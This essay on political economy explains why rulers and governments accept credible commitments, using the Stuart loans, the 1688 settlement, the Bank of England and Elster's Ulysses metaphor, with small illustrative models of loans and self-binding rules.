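# Why dominant actors sometimes bind themselves through credible commitments

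## What a credible commitment is and why the powerful find it hard to make one

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, either because keeping it will suit the promiser when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. Economists and game theorists developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Political scientists now use it to explain why some rulers, ruling parties, states and companies accept limits on their own power, such as constitutions, independent courts and central banks, or laws that lapse on a fixed date. Credible commitments are especially hard for a dominant actor, one that can usually get its way against the others in its setting, because it could break most of its promises and suffer little for it, and everyone it deals with knows this.

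A ruler who cannot bind himself has trouble borrowing. A lender can sue a merchant who fails to repay, but has to sue a king in the king's own courts, and may lose other property for trying. So lenders ask the king for more interest or hide their money, and he can end up with worse credit than a much weaker borrower. The political scientist Gary Cox, in *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, points out that elites in seventeenth-century Europe would have known Machiavelli's advice to rulers to break their word when keeping it would hurt them. Many would also have known Grotius's remark that nearly all jurists thought human law could not enforce a king's contracts with his subjects. Subjects do not willingly buy such promises. James I of England put baronetcies (hereditary titles) on sale at £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number, then sold more until the price fell to £220,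 leaving the early buyers with titles worth much less than they had paid.

Hobbes stated the general difficulty: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". A sovereign who can repeal any law can repeal the inconvenient ones. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, finds this logic compelling but far from conclusive. He notes that private people can ask the state to enforce their contracts, while a state has no higher state to enforce its own.

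The result is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side will have reason to break it later. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), describes a simple case. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would promise to keep quiet, but once free he will have reason to talk. Both want a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. The prisoner is hardly dominant, but like the king, he will act last, and nobody will be able to make him act as agreed.

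### Why good intentions do not solve it

Even a government that is neither greedy nor short-sighted can have this trouble. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined policymakers who understand exactly how their policies work and agree on how to measure the public good. Suppose it is best for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them. The government announces that it will build no dams. People expect it to relent once the houses are up, so they build, and it does relent. Patents have the same structure. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

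Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best today stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. It arises because people act today on their guesses about tomorrow's policy. A planner who could fix everything at the outset would count that influence. By tomorrow, today's behaviour is in the past, the influence drops out of the calculation, and a different policy looks best. Kydland and Prescott's two-period model isolates the missing piece. Write S for social welfare, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in the two periods, and π₂ for policy in the second. The condition for the best plan contains a term that the policymaker of period two leaves out:

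(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part outside the brackets is the effect of later policy on earlier behaviour, and the part inside is the effect of that behaviour on welfare. If either is zero, the problem disappears. Otherwise, a policymaker who chooses the best policy at each step ends up with a worse result than one who cannot change policy later. In their model of inflation, discretion leads to too much inflation without reducing unemployment, because the public expects the inflation.

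For Kydland and Prescott, the problem arises because no mechanism makes later policymakers weigh the effect of their choices on what people did earlier. They are explicit that myopia is not the cause, since their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on a conflict of interests. A well-meaning dominant actor therefore has a commitment problem too, and telling people about its good intentions will not remove it.

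### An illustrative loan

The usual reply is that a ruler who will want to borrow again has a reason to repay, which is to protect his or her reputation. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how strong that reason is.

A ruler owes 110, and no court or army can make him pay. If he pays, the lenders keep lending, which is worth 15 to him in every later period. If he defaults, they never lend to him again. He values a gain one period away at a fraction d of its full value (the discount factor), a gain two periods away at d², and so on. Future credit is therefore worth 15d + 15d² + 15d³ + …, or 15d/(1 − d). He repays only if this is at least 110, which requires d to be at least 0.88.

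With d at 0.9, future credit is worth 135 to the ruler, so he repays the 110. If a war starts, he may not survive it, so he values the future less. If d falls to 0.8, future credit is worth only 60, and he keeps the 110. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give this as a main reason why reputation alone so often failed in early modern Europe, where wars were frequent and increasingly expensive. They also mention that reputation is weaker when a ruler can turn to new lenders, because default then costs him less. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. If new lenders reduce the cost of default from 15 a period to 5, the ruler loses only 45 in future credit by defaulting, even with d at 0.9, so he keeps the 110.

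Lenders can make the same calculation. Suppose a ruler asks them for 100 now, to be repaid as 110, and they put the chance of war before the due date at one in four. They would get back 82.5 on average, so they either refuse or demand about 133 to break even. But the larger repayment gives the ruler more to gain by defaulting. In peacetime, the ruler would have comfortably repaid 110 to keep future credit worth 135, but at 133 the higher charge for the risk of default in war nearly makes default worthwhile in peace too.

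He does better by making default more costly to himself. Suppose he first hands the lenders property worth 50 to him, which he loses if he fails to pay. A wartime default then costs him 60 plus 50, exactly the 110 he would save, so he is just willing to repay and the loan can go ahead on the original terms. This is precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own future options to get a better result. It makes the loan self-enforcing in war as well as in peace, meaning that each party with the power to break the arrangement prefers to keep it. North and Weingast see political institutions in much the same way, as additions to reputation that bind when reputation alone does not.

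### The power to bind oneself

Being able to pledge 50 benefits the ruler if the pledge gets him a loan he could not otherwise have had. Schelling observed that corporations similarly benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if nobody could sue it. He also argued that self-binding can win a larger share of a bargain. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

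The bet works only if the seller sees it and cannot pay the third party a small sum to cancel it. If the seller has meanwhile sworn to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale. So an actor that binds itself does not necessarily benefit anyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it makes threats believable as well as promises, and can lock in a mistake. Its example is Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. The system made retaliation credible and would have been very hard to call off.

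### The main devices

A dominant actor that wants people to believe it has a fairly short menu.

- It can stake its reputation, so that breaking one promise costs it later bargains.
- It can share a veto, creating a veto point: a person or body whose consent is needed for a change.
- It can delegate the decision to someone with reasons of their own to keep the promise, as governments do with independent central banks.
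- It can put up assets that it forfeits if it defaults.
- It can attach an expiry date to a power or law, which changes the reversion point (what happens if nobody agrees on anything new), so that doing nothing ends the power instead of prolonging it.
- It can remove the option itself, as when two countries that want to keep an island out of military use destroy whatever made it useful.

All of these have drawbacks. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) identifies a trade-off that particularly affects the powerful, which is that whatever makes a commitment hard to undo also tends to make it hard to adopt. An actor that can bind itself by decree can also release itself that way. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which threatened automatic spending cuts to balance the budget by 1991. Congress exempted some crucial programmes from the cuts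 and, in 1987, changed the schedule. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Delegation involves a similar trade-off, because a more independent delegate makes the promise more credible but can also more easily use that independence against whoever granted it.

Levinson raises a deeper objection, that saying a court or parliament will hold the ruler to his word "just pushes the puzzle back", because something must then stop the ruler from abolishing it. The pledge of 50 has the same problem if the ruler's soldiers can take the property back. Levinson's partial answer is that institutions can outlast the wishes of the powerful when replacing them would mean a damaging fight over what comes next, and when many people have invested in working within them. That seems right, but it makes durability a matter of degree, dependent on who else has a stake in the institutions.

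### Who is binding whom

Writers often confuse three situations: an actor limiting itself, an actor limiting its successors, and other people limiting the actor. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes the first two using two hypothetical governments. One is fanatically religious and writes Sunday closing into the constitution. It never wanted the shops open, so it gives up no policy it wanted, and the rule restricts shopkeepers and later governments instead. The other government limits itself by adding a constitutional ban on subsidies that it would be tempted to pay to public enterprises. It does so because the managers of those enterprises do not believe its threats to stop covering their losses.

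The two amendments look alike from the outside, and a single measure can bind both its makers and others. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) asks whether legislatures that write constitutions are binding themselves or binding others to enlarge their own freedom of action. Binding successors is also harder than it looks. As the Federalists left office in the United States in 1801, they entrenched themselves in the judiciary. Levinson recounts that Jefferson's party promptly repealed the law the Federalists had used, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into compliance.

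The word "commitment" can mislead when other people impose the limit. A king who signs a charter because his opponents have beaten him has not bound himself in any useful sense, though the document may say that he has. North and Weingast's account of England after 1688 is somewhat ambiguous in this way, since it describes a government gaining the ability to commit but also explains the new institutions by the goals of the revolution's winners. Even Ulysses, the stock image of self-binding, needed a crew to keep him at the mast, and Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew knew which Ulysses to trust. A limit that an actor chose for its own benefit should last as long as the benefit does, whereas one that others forced on it should last as long as they are strong enough to enforce it.

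There are four competing explanations for why a dominant actor ends up under limits. The exchange explanation is that it gives up some power to get money or cooperation that it cannot take by force. The self-protection explanation is that it fears its own later choices and acts now to prevent them. The insurance explanation is that it accepts limits now so that they will restrain its successors after it loses power. The sceptical explanation is that dominant actors seldom bind themselves, and that the limits that hold are the ones other people can impose.

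## The case that rulers accept limits to gain money and cooperation

The best-known version of the exchange explanation is North and Weingast's account of England before and after 1688. That year, opponents of James II drove him out, and Parliament began to rewrite the terms on which his successors, William and Mary, would rule. In this account, the Stuart kings before William had terrible credit because they could break their promises almost at will. William could borrow far more than any of them because he could not break his.

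### How the Stuarts borrowed

In 1617 James I borrowed £96,466 in London at 10% for one year. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid nothing for several years, while the lenders nominally agreed to a renewal each year. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8% without their consent, and it did not repay them until 1628.

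The Crown took similar loans in 1604–5, 1611–12 and 1625 and broke the terms of all of them. In July 1616 it still owed £112,000 of the £116,381 it had borrowed in 1611–12. Historians call these forced loans because the Crown obtained them under threat. When Charles I raised another in 1626, his officials jailed leading refusers or conscripted them for service abroad. Calling the levy a loan meant that the king did not need Parliament's consent, but by the 1630s neither London nor foreign lenders would lend to him.

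The kings were short of money throughout. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It covered such deficits by selling Crown lands, which had supplied about half its income when James came to the throne, so each sale made the next deficit bigger. It also sold monopolies over existing trades such as soap and starch. North and Weingast consider such a grant worse than a 100% tax on profits, because people already in the trade also lost the value of their investments. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety.

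Parliament offered to vote taxes if the king would give up practices like these. He refused, Parliament withheld the money, and the Crown looked even harder for property to take. In 1624, Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing businesses, but the Crown evaded the ban. It could issue proclamations with much the same effect as laws, dismiss judges who ruled against it, and take cases to the Star Chamber, a royal court that could reverse judgments it disliked.

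### The Stop of the Exchequer

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and civil war and a republic followed. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II borrowed on a much sounder footing than his father and grandfather had, until he defaulted in 1672. British History Online's *Introduction* (1908) to the Treasury records of those years reconstructs how the default happened. Parliament had promised Charles £1.2 million a year, but the taxes it granted yielded only £800,000 to £900,000, well below the cost of government even in peacetime. The Treasury therefore borrowed against future taxes and repaid lenders in the order it had registered their loans. From 1669 it also issued paper orders without receiving loans in return, payable from revenues it had already pledged a year or more ahead. Departments used these orders to pay their bills or sold them to bankers.

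On 2 January 1672 the king's Council met to discuss suspending payment on the orders. The Earl of Anglesey wrote in his diary that he and most of the Council advised against it, but Charles went ahead. A few days later he called in the bankers and assured them that he would repay them punctually. He stopped payment for a year, then extended the stop to May 1673. By then he had collected and spent the taxes that should have repaid the orders. He owed the bankers about £1.17 million, not counting his debt to Sir Robert Vyner, the largest creditor. British History Online calls the episode "the first acknowledged bankruptcy in English History".

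It also puts much of the blame on Parliament, which never supplied the income it had promised. That makes Charles look less like a predator, but the case still fits North and Weingast's argument about reputation fairly well. Until 1672 the Treasury had repaid registered loans scrupulously, and it had strong reasons to continue. Charles then stopped payment to free money for a fleet to fight the Dutch.

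A ruler fighting for survival cares little about future credit, so North and Weingast doubt that rulers can establish commitment by setting a precedent of responsible behaviour, and say that such cases are very rare. A useful limit has to hold in an emergency but still let the government respond. England achieved this by letting the king change the terms of a loan only if Parliament agreed.

### What the settlement changed

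After 1688 Parliament closed off the main ways in which earlier kings had escaped their promises.

Parliament first re-established its exclusive right to impose new taxes. It also reduced the income that the Crown could collect independently, partly by granting some taxes only for limited periods. In the 1630s, Charles I had raised enough from new customs duties to come close to governing without Parliament indefinitely. These changes prevented later monarchs from doing the same, and they also lost the power to call or dismiss Parliament solely at their own discretion.

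Parliament then gained the right to audit government spending for the first time. Together with Parliament's veto over spending, the audits made it harder for a king to ask for money for one purpose and use it for another.

Parliament also placed the king's power to issue proclamations under the common law and abolished the royal courts that had enforced them. Judges now kept their posts during good behaviour, so a king could no longer dismiss them for ruling against him. Removing a judge required a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses of Parliament.

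The remaining changes dealt directly with loans. For each new long-term loan, Parliament passed a new tax and earmarked it to pay the interest. The first large loan of this kind, for £1 million, came in 1693. Charles had acted alone in 1672 when he diverted taxes already pledged to the bankers, but a king now needed Parliament's agreement to divert an earmarked tax. Some of the taxes raised less than expected, so in 1698 the government set up a separate fund to cover the shortfalls. Lenders then no longer had to worry about which tax backed their loan.

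By 1694 the government had spent the £1 million and wanted another large loan. It invited the subscribers to form a company, the Bank of England, which would manage the government's loan accounts and make sure lenders received their payments. The Bank could not lend to the Crown or buy Crown lands without Parliament's explicit consent. The Bank itself also constrained the Crown, because loans to the Crown went through it and it would have had to stop payment at once if the government had stopped paying interest on its existing debt. A king who defaulted on one loan would therefore have had trouble using the next. This also made it harder for a king to turn on his old lenders once he had found new ones, as Edward I had done.

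*Sovereign credibility and public revenue* has a formula for what such changes are worth to a government that wants to sell its promises:

E(V) = P × E(Vr) + (1 − P) × E(VM)

Here E(V) is the most that a risk-neutral lender would pay for a government's promise, and P is the lender's estimate of the chance that the government will be unable to rewrite the promise on its own when it falls due. E(Vr) is what the lender expects to receive if the government is bound, and E(VM) is what the lender expects if it is free to do as it likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenders expect 105 from a bound government and 60 from a free one. If they put P at 0.2, the promise sells for 69. If they put it at 0.9, the government gets 100.5 for the same promise, about 46% more.

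Cox adds that a legal commitment is only as strong as its weakest link. A king who cannot rewrite a loan can still default if he can sack the judge who would enforce it, so removing one way to default may hardly change P if others remain. This would explain why decades of piecemeal limits on the Stuarts had achieved so little. Cox therefore also argues that Parliament needed control over new promises as well as old ones, since issuing more can make the old ones less valuable. The Crown kept its legal right to borrow but could now use it only on the advice of ministers whom Parliament could remove.

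### Why the king kept to it

William could have tried to undo all this, as James II probably would have. North and Weingast give two reasons why the arrangement was self-enforcing.

One constraint on the Crown was the threat of removal. Its opponents had dethroned two kings in forty years, and the Declaration of Rights set out the sort of conduct that could lead to a third king's removal. But the fall of James II also showed how hard it was to carry out such a threat. In the 1680s the Crown had rewritten the charters of many towns to shut out the Whigs, the party that opposed it. These towns then sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of whom was a Whig. The strategy nearly worked, and James lost his throne only after he turned on his own supporters and they joined the opposition.

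William also had a financial reason to accept limits on his power. In return for a larger say in government, Parliament agreed to supply enough tax revenue to put the government on a sound footing. William then had much less reason to seize property, and he could fight the major war he wanted against France. North and Weingast think the bargain suited him so well that he helped set the precedents that entrenched it.

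These two reasons probably depended on each other. A king under threat but without money would have kept looking for ways around the rules, as the earlier Stuarts had, while one with plenty of money and nothing to fear could have taken the taxes and ignored the conditions.

### Why Parliament did not behave like the Stuarts

A parliamentary veto over the king would have done little for lenders if Parliament had then started seizing property itself. North and Weingast do not suppose that its members were any better than the kings. Their main answer is that Parliament could not act alone. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, solely for the purposes the Crown had proposed. Anyone who wanted a favour at public expense therefore needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the courts. Members of a legislature also have many different interests, which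 makes favours harder to arrange than when one king could grant them.

They add that in the 1640s Parliament had dismantled the central machinery that the early Stuarts used to override property rights. Many people would have opposed rebuilding even a small version for fear that it would grow. The Whigs who came to dominate Parliament also drew their support from commercial groups that wanted the government to leave business and the courts alone.

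The last of these reasons is weaker than the others because it depends on who happened to be in power. The balance between Crown and Parliament was not permanent either, though by North and Weingast's reckoning it lasted well over sixty years, which is a long time for a lender. They say that its designers worried far more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament, and that the checks on Parliament faded as the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century.

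### The evidence from borrowing

If the settlement made its promises more believable, the government should have been able to borrow more on better terms. North and Weingast's figures show a very large change.

| Year | Government spending (£ million) | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on long-term loans at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | 1.0 | Only small short-term loans, at 6–30% |
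| 1695 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 14% (1693); 14% and 8% (1694) |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 5.6 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |
| 1740 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 3% (1739) |

The English government's debt rose from between 2 and 3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. Inflation does not explain the increase, because prices rose by only about a fifth between 1690 and 1710 and then fell back. When the Bank of England opened its first subscription, its founders expected money to come in slowly and thought the venture might fail. Investors took up a third of the loan on the first day and another third over the next two days.

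North and Weingast rely most on the fact that government debt rose while interest rates fell. A borrower who suddenly wants much more money would normally have to pay a higher rate. Between the 1690s and the 1730s, the debt grew several times over while the rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% to 3%. They infer that lenders thought the government had become a much safer borrower.

The early jump in lending seems to be the strongest part of this evidence. Ordinary economic growth does not multiply a government's debt by nearly seventeen in nine years, and the Stuarts had fought expensive wars without being able to borrow nearly as much. Interest rates fell more slowly and less evenly. The government was still paying 14% five years after the revolution and paid 8% on a loan in 1698. Critics attribute the later decline to party politics or victory in war.

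They also claim that the government had become more respectful of private property in general, though they have less evidence for this. Annual trading in one class of short-term securities grew from about £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s, and banks multiplied in London. But they acknowledge that the data are too sparse for a major test.

North and Weingast argue that England could not have beaten France without its new ability to borrow. In 1690 France was the leading power in Europe. Louis XIV had also made deals with his subjects for revenue, but no lasting institutions backed them. By 1765, after the Seven Years' War, France had lost Canada and Louisiana and was close to bankruptcy. Schultz and Weingast generalise the argument in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), which argues that states can borrow more when lenders can punish leaders who default, and that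 this gives such states an advantage in long rivalries.

### When a veto is worth accepting

The claim is that a dominant actor will accept a veto when what others will then supply is worth more to it than what it could seize. Suppose a ruler could take S pounds without anyone's consent, and others would supply L pounds if they had a veto. Money that comes with conditions is usually worth less to him than money he can spend as he pleases, so let v be the value to him of a pound with conditions as a fraction of a pound without them. He should accept the veto if v × L is greater than S.

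The English figures give a rough sense of scale. If S is the £1.8 million that the government spent in 1688 and L is the £7.9 million that it spent in 1697, the veto is worth accepting if v is above about 0.23. This comparison makes the bargain look better than it was, because 1697 was a war year and much of the money was borrowed. Even so, a king could have strongly disliked Parliament's conditions and still gained by accepting them.

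Parliament had offered the earlier Stuarts a similar exchange, and the same inequality may explain why they turned it down. In the 1630s Charles I could raise almost enough without Parliament, so S was high relative to anything Parliament was likely to offer. For Charles II, v was low. British History Online suggests that he would have been better off making Parliament pay for the national services and keeping his own income, but neither side considered such a partnership. Parliament also detested his pro-French foreign policy and would not have wanted to pay for it. William wanted to fight France, and Parliament was willing to fund that, so he gave up little of what he cared about most by accepting the veto.

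The claim also assumes that people can withhold what the ruler wants, since he has no reason to give up power for money he can get anyway. Merchants can hide their money or move it abroad, and lenders can refuse to lend, but a landowner who fears an invasion may pay for the army whether or not the king has given him a veto.

Force matters for the same reason, since S depends on how much resistance a ruler can overcome. North and Weingast believe that the Crown's opponents would probably have lost the civil war if the king had started with a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. They also write that the new institutions "were forced, often violently, upon the Crown". So the exchange is a better explanation of why William found the limits worth keeping than of how England got them. By the time he was offered the bargain, two kings had lost their thrones trying to rule without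 it, which made seizing property look much worse.

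## The case that actors bind themselves against their own later choices

In the self-protection explanation, a ruler limits his own power because he expects to use it badly later. Nobody has to offer him anything in return, whereas William accepted limits in return for money. Ulysses similarly had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to lure him to his death.

The philosopher Jon Elster did much to turn this story into a theory. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he described Ulysses as a man who knew he was weak and achieved indirectly what a stronger-willed man could have done directly. Elster considered him neither fully rational nor helpless. He suggested that societies might do something similar through constitutions, but by 2000 he had largely abandoned the idea.

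### What counts as binding oneself

Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, picks out five conditions for precommitment from Elster's book.

1. The actor decides something now in order to make a particular later decision more likely. A smoker who stops buying cigarettes meets this condition, but one who forgets them at home does not.
2. If the act changes the actor's later options, it must not leave all the old ones in place. Someone who is afraid of misusing a medicine achieves little by putting it in another room, and more by asking the pharmacist to dispense a little at a time.
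3. The act must set some process going in the outside world.
4. Taking the step now must be easier than making the right choice later would be without it.
5. It must be something the actor does, not something it merely fails to do.

Resolving to do something does not count as self-binding, because it changes nothing in the outside world. Elster called it deciding to decide. He did not think it always fails, but people who have often broken a resolution have good reason to expect to break the next one.

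Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives more weight to plain decisions. In Verbeek's version of the Ulysses story, an office worker has decided to go home to dinner and will pass a bar where his friends will call him in. Verbeek argues that because the plan is sensible, the worker has a reason to keep walking, and that reopening the question would be irrational unless he learned something new.

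People who want to escape a promise are good at finding new excuses. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, an opium addict, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops. When the man barred his way, Coleridge announced "a shocking emergency", told him to forget his earlier instructions and threatened to sue him for assault. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), uses this story to show that the helper must be independent of the person who gives the instructions, because otherwise that person can revoke them.

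When someone changes a plan because they have learned more, nothing has gone wrong. Precommitment makes sense only if the actor has some reason, in advance, to trust its later judgement less than its present one.

### Passion, impatience and strategy

The oldest reason for actors to bind themselves is to guard against their own passions. Seneca writes that after winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had apparently opposed Caesar or stayed neutral, and burned them. Caesar was usually moderate in his anger, Seneca says, but preferred to avoid the possibility of it. This is a rare case of a dominant actor who needed nobody to hold him to his decision, because he could not recover the letters. But burning them must also have reassured Pompey's supporters, so Caesar may also have been seeking their cooperation.

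Actors also bind themselves because of time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's version, the problem arises from other people's expectations about future policy. Elster describes a version that involves only one person, who owns a bottle of wine that would give him 2.75 units of pleasure this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after. He values a pleasure t years away at 1/(1 + t) of its full amount. Today the three choices are worth 2.75, 2.5 and 3 to him, so he would like to wait two years. But next year he will drink the wine, because the 5 will be available at once and the 9, still a year away, will be worth only 4.5. If he foresees this, he drinks it today, since that is worth 2.75 to him and drinking it next year is worth only 2.5. He does better by asking the wine seller to store it until the third year. Governments face similar temptations when they print money before an election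 or impose tariffs to please a lobby. Both examples come from *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* (2025), the University of Oxford's notice of a lecture by Pelc.

Actors also bind themselves for strategic advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may give way. The general may not doubt his own judgement and, like Schelling's house buyer, may only want to change what someone else does. But Elster points out that people also burn their bridges to stop themselves from giving in to fear. An observer would find it hard to tell these motives apart, though only the general who burns the bridge out of fear is guarding against his own later choices.

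### From a person to a constitution

Spinoza compared kings with Ulysses in the seventeenth century, in a passage that opens the chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The Persians worshipped their kings as gods, Spinoza wrote, yet even the kings could not repeal an established law. He regarded fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks them are still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by ignoring his pleas to be untied. Spinoza added that kings usually tell their judges to disregard even the king if he commands something against the law.

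Spinoza took his example of a king bound by his own law from the Book of Daniel, but the story shows how such a commitment can do harm. Officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree, then use it against Daniel, whom Darius wants to save. Darius spends the day looking for a way out, but he cannot change his own law and has to send Daniel to the lions.

Later writers applied the idea to whole peoples. The American politician John Potter Stockton called constitutions chains that men put on in their sane moments, and Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter sober binding Peter drunk. In 1979 Elster suggested that regular elections might be how voters protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. If they could recall their representatives at any moment, policy might change direction constantly.

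Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, defended constitutional limits without assuming that anyone would become irrational. As Kis summarises the argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), a group cannot decide anything together until it has settled on a way of deciding, and it will make no progress if that procedure is always open to challenge. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore enable later generations to make collective decisions that they otherwise could not.

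This argument probably applies better to a ruling party than to a king, because a king can make decisions without a constitution, but a party whose members cannot agree on how to choose a leader is in trouble. The argument also explains only why a group would want some settled procedure, even one that leaves the dominant actor free to do as it likes.

### Elster's retreat

In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits much of his change of view to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He notes that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

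One of Elster's reasons was that a society is unlike an individual, who may have impulsive desires but also has a part that makes long-term plans and can restrain those desires. No group in a society has a natural claim to that role. When constitution-makers say that the people are binding themselves, Elster usually sees a majority binding a minority, or one generation binding the next.

He also noticed that constitution-makers are often swayed by passion themselves, since countries tend to write constitutions in turbulent times. In September 1789 the French assembly debated whether to have a second legislative chamber, which might have slowed rash decisions. Adrien Duquesnoy, a member, wrote in his journal that the assembly would never vote for two chambers while feelings ran so high, even though a single chamber could have terrible effects in such an impetuous nation.

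Elster's other main reason was that a society has nobody outside it who can force it to keep its commitments. A person can hand control to a clinic or a bank. A country can at most turn to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can make breaking a commitment more expensive but not impossible. The country can also amend its constitution. A constitution that is too hard to amend may stop the country from saving itself in an emergency, but one that is easy to amend may not restrain anyone.

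These objections affect a single ruler differently. A king is one person, so he can have a calm self and an angry self, and the complaint that society is not an individual does not apply to him. But the lack of an outsider to hold him to his commitments is a worse problem, because everyone near him depends on him. Elster gives the example of Mao Zedong, who told his staff to ignore any orders he gave after taking sleeping pills. Once, after taking them, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted. Mao said they did and told the aide to hurry.

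Mao's aide had to decide which Mao to obey, as in Pelc's question about which Ulysses to trust. Mao could still punish disobedience after taking the pills, so the aide was unlikely to follow his earlier order. It is also unclear whether the aide should have followed it, since the invitation began the thaw between China and the United States.

### Whether later disagreement is weakness of will

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that the comparison with Ulysses fails for a different reason. Ulysses is out of his mind when he begs the crew to untie him, but a later majority that wants to change the constitution may have thought about it as carefully as the founders did. Waldron sees no grounds for treating the founders' view as what the people really think and the later view as a lapse. If the worry is panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it and still leave the majority in charge.

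He also objected that the crew had exact instructions, while judges have to interpret abstract principles and so exercise power of their own. He made a similar point about a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. The friend must judge whether to hand them back, so the drinker no longer fully controls his own precommitment. Rothwell replies that losing control is the point of handing over the keys. That seems right about the drinker, but his friend has little to gain from keeping the keys, whereas a court or parliament that restrains a ruler may enjoy the power.

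Rothwell also argues that commitments need not be self-imposed, so a constitution can commit people who never chose it. This may justify calling a constitution a commitment, but it does not help to explain why a dominant actor would choose to limit itself. More usefully, she notes that discussions of constitutions tend to assume that a real constraint makes an action impossible, although Elster's 1979 book also counted measures that only make it less attractive. When Charles de Gaulle wanted to give up smoking, he told all his friends, so that he would be embarrassed if he smoked again. On this view, a constitution can restrain a ruler who is able to break it, provided that breaking it would have bad consequences for him.

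Kis answers Waldron more directly. He accepts that later citizens may be rational and that judges use their own judgement. But he argues that rational people can still have good reason to bind themselves to a procedure that is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions, even without knowing in advance what those decisions should be. His main example is elected government. One voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding a referendum and therefore little reason to study the question, whereas a representative has the time, the staff and a vote that might matter. However, representatives may go along with a mistaken belief among voters whose support they need. Kis thinks judges who do not face election can correct some of the resulting injustices.

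Kis replaces the crew's exact instructions with control after the fact. Voters can remove representatives, and legislators can overrule a court by amending the constitution, though he thinks this should be difficult. He also points out that Waldron's objections would rule out the elected legislatures Waldron defends, because representatives also use their own judgement and may disagree with most of the people they represent.

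I would not expect this to persuade a determined opponent of judicial review, who will doubt that judges are better placed to decide.

Kis also assumes that everyone involved is public-spirited, whereas a dominant actor might pick the procedure that suits it. But his argument shows how an actor could sensibly bind itself without being sure what it ought to want.

### When an actor doubts its own values

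Suppose a powerful actor is unsure of its values. They might be wrong now and improve as it learns, or they might be right now and power might corrupt them. Binding itself now guards against corruption but makes it harder for the actor to change course if it later learns that its values were wrong.

Verbeek gives an example of a change that nobody should guard against. Mark, aged 11, finds girls disgusting, but he has noticed that slightly older boys do not, so he expects to change too. He has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at 16, so he should not swear off girls for life. The commuting Ulysses, by contrast, has some reason to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar, although he accepts that it might be correct.

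A simple model shows how much depends on this difference. An actor adopts a rule and later wants to drop it. With probability p, its judgement has become corrupted, and dropping the rule would do harm H. Otherwise it has learned something, and keeping the rule would cost G. The expected losses are:

- (1 − p)G if the rule is fixed
- pH if the actor can drop the rule whenever it likes
- apH + b(1 − p)G if only other people can release it, where a is the chance that they release a corrupted actor and b is the chance that they refuse one that has learned something

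The numbers in the table are invented. In every row, b is 0.3. Unless a row shows a different value, p is 0.5, H is 100, G is 40 and a is 0.2.

| Situation | Fixed rule | Actor can drop it | Others can release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Little reason for self-distrust (p = 0.1) | 36 | 10 | 12.8 |
| Corruption would be disastrous (H = 1,000) | 20 | 500 | 106 |
| Either mistake would be disastrous (H and G = 1,000) | 500 | 500 | 250 |
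| The actor can intimidate the others (a = 0.8) | 20 | 50 | 46 |

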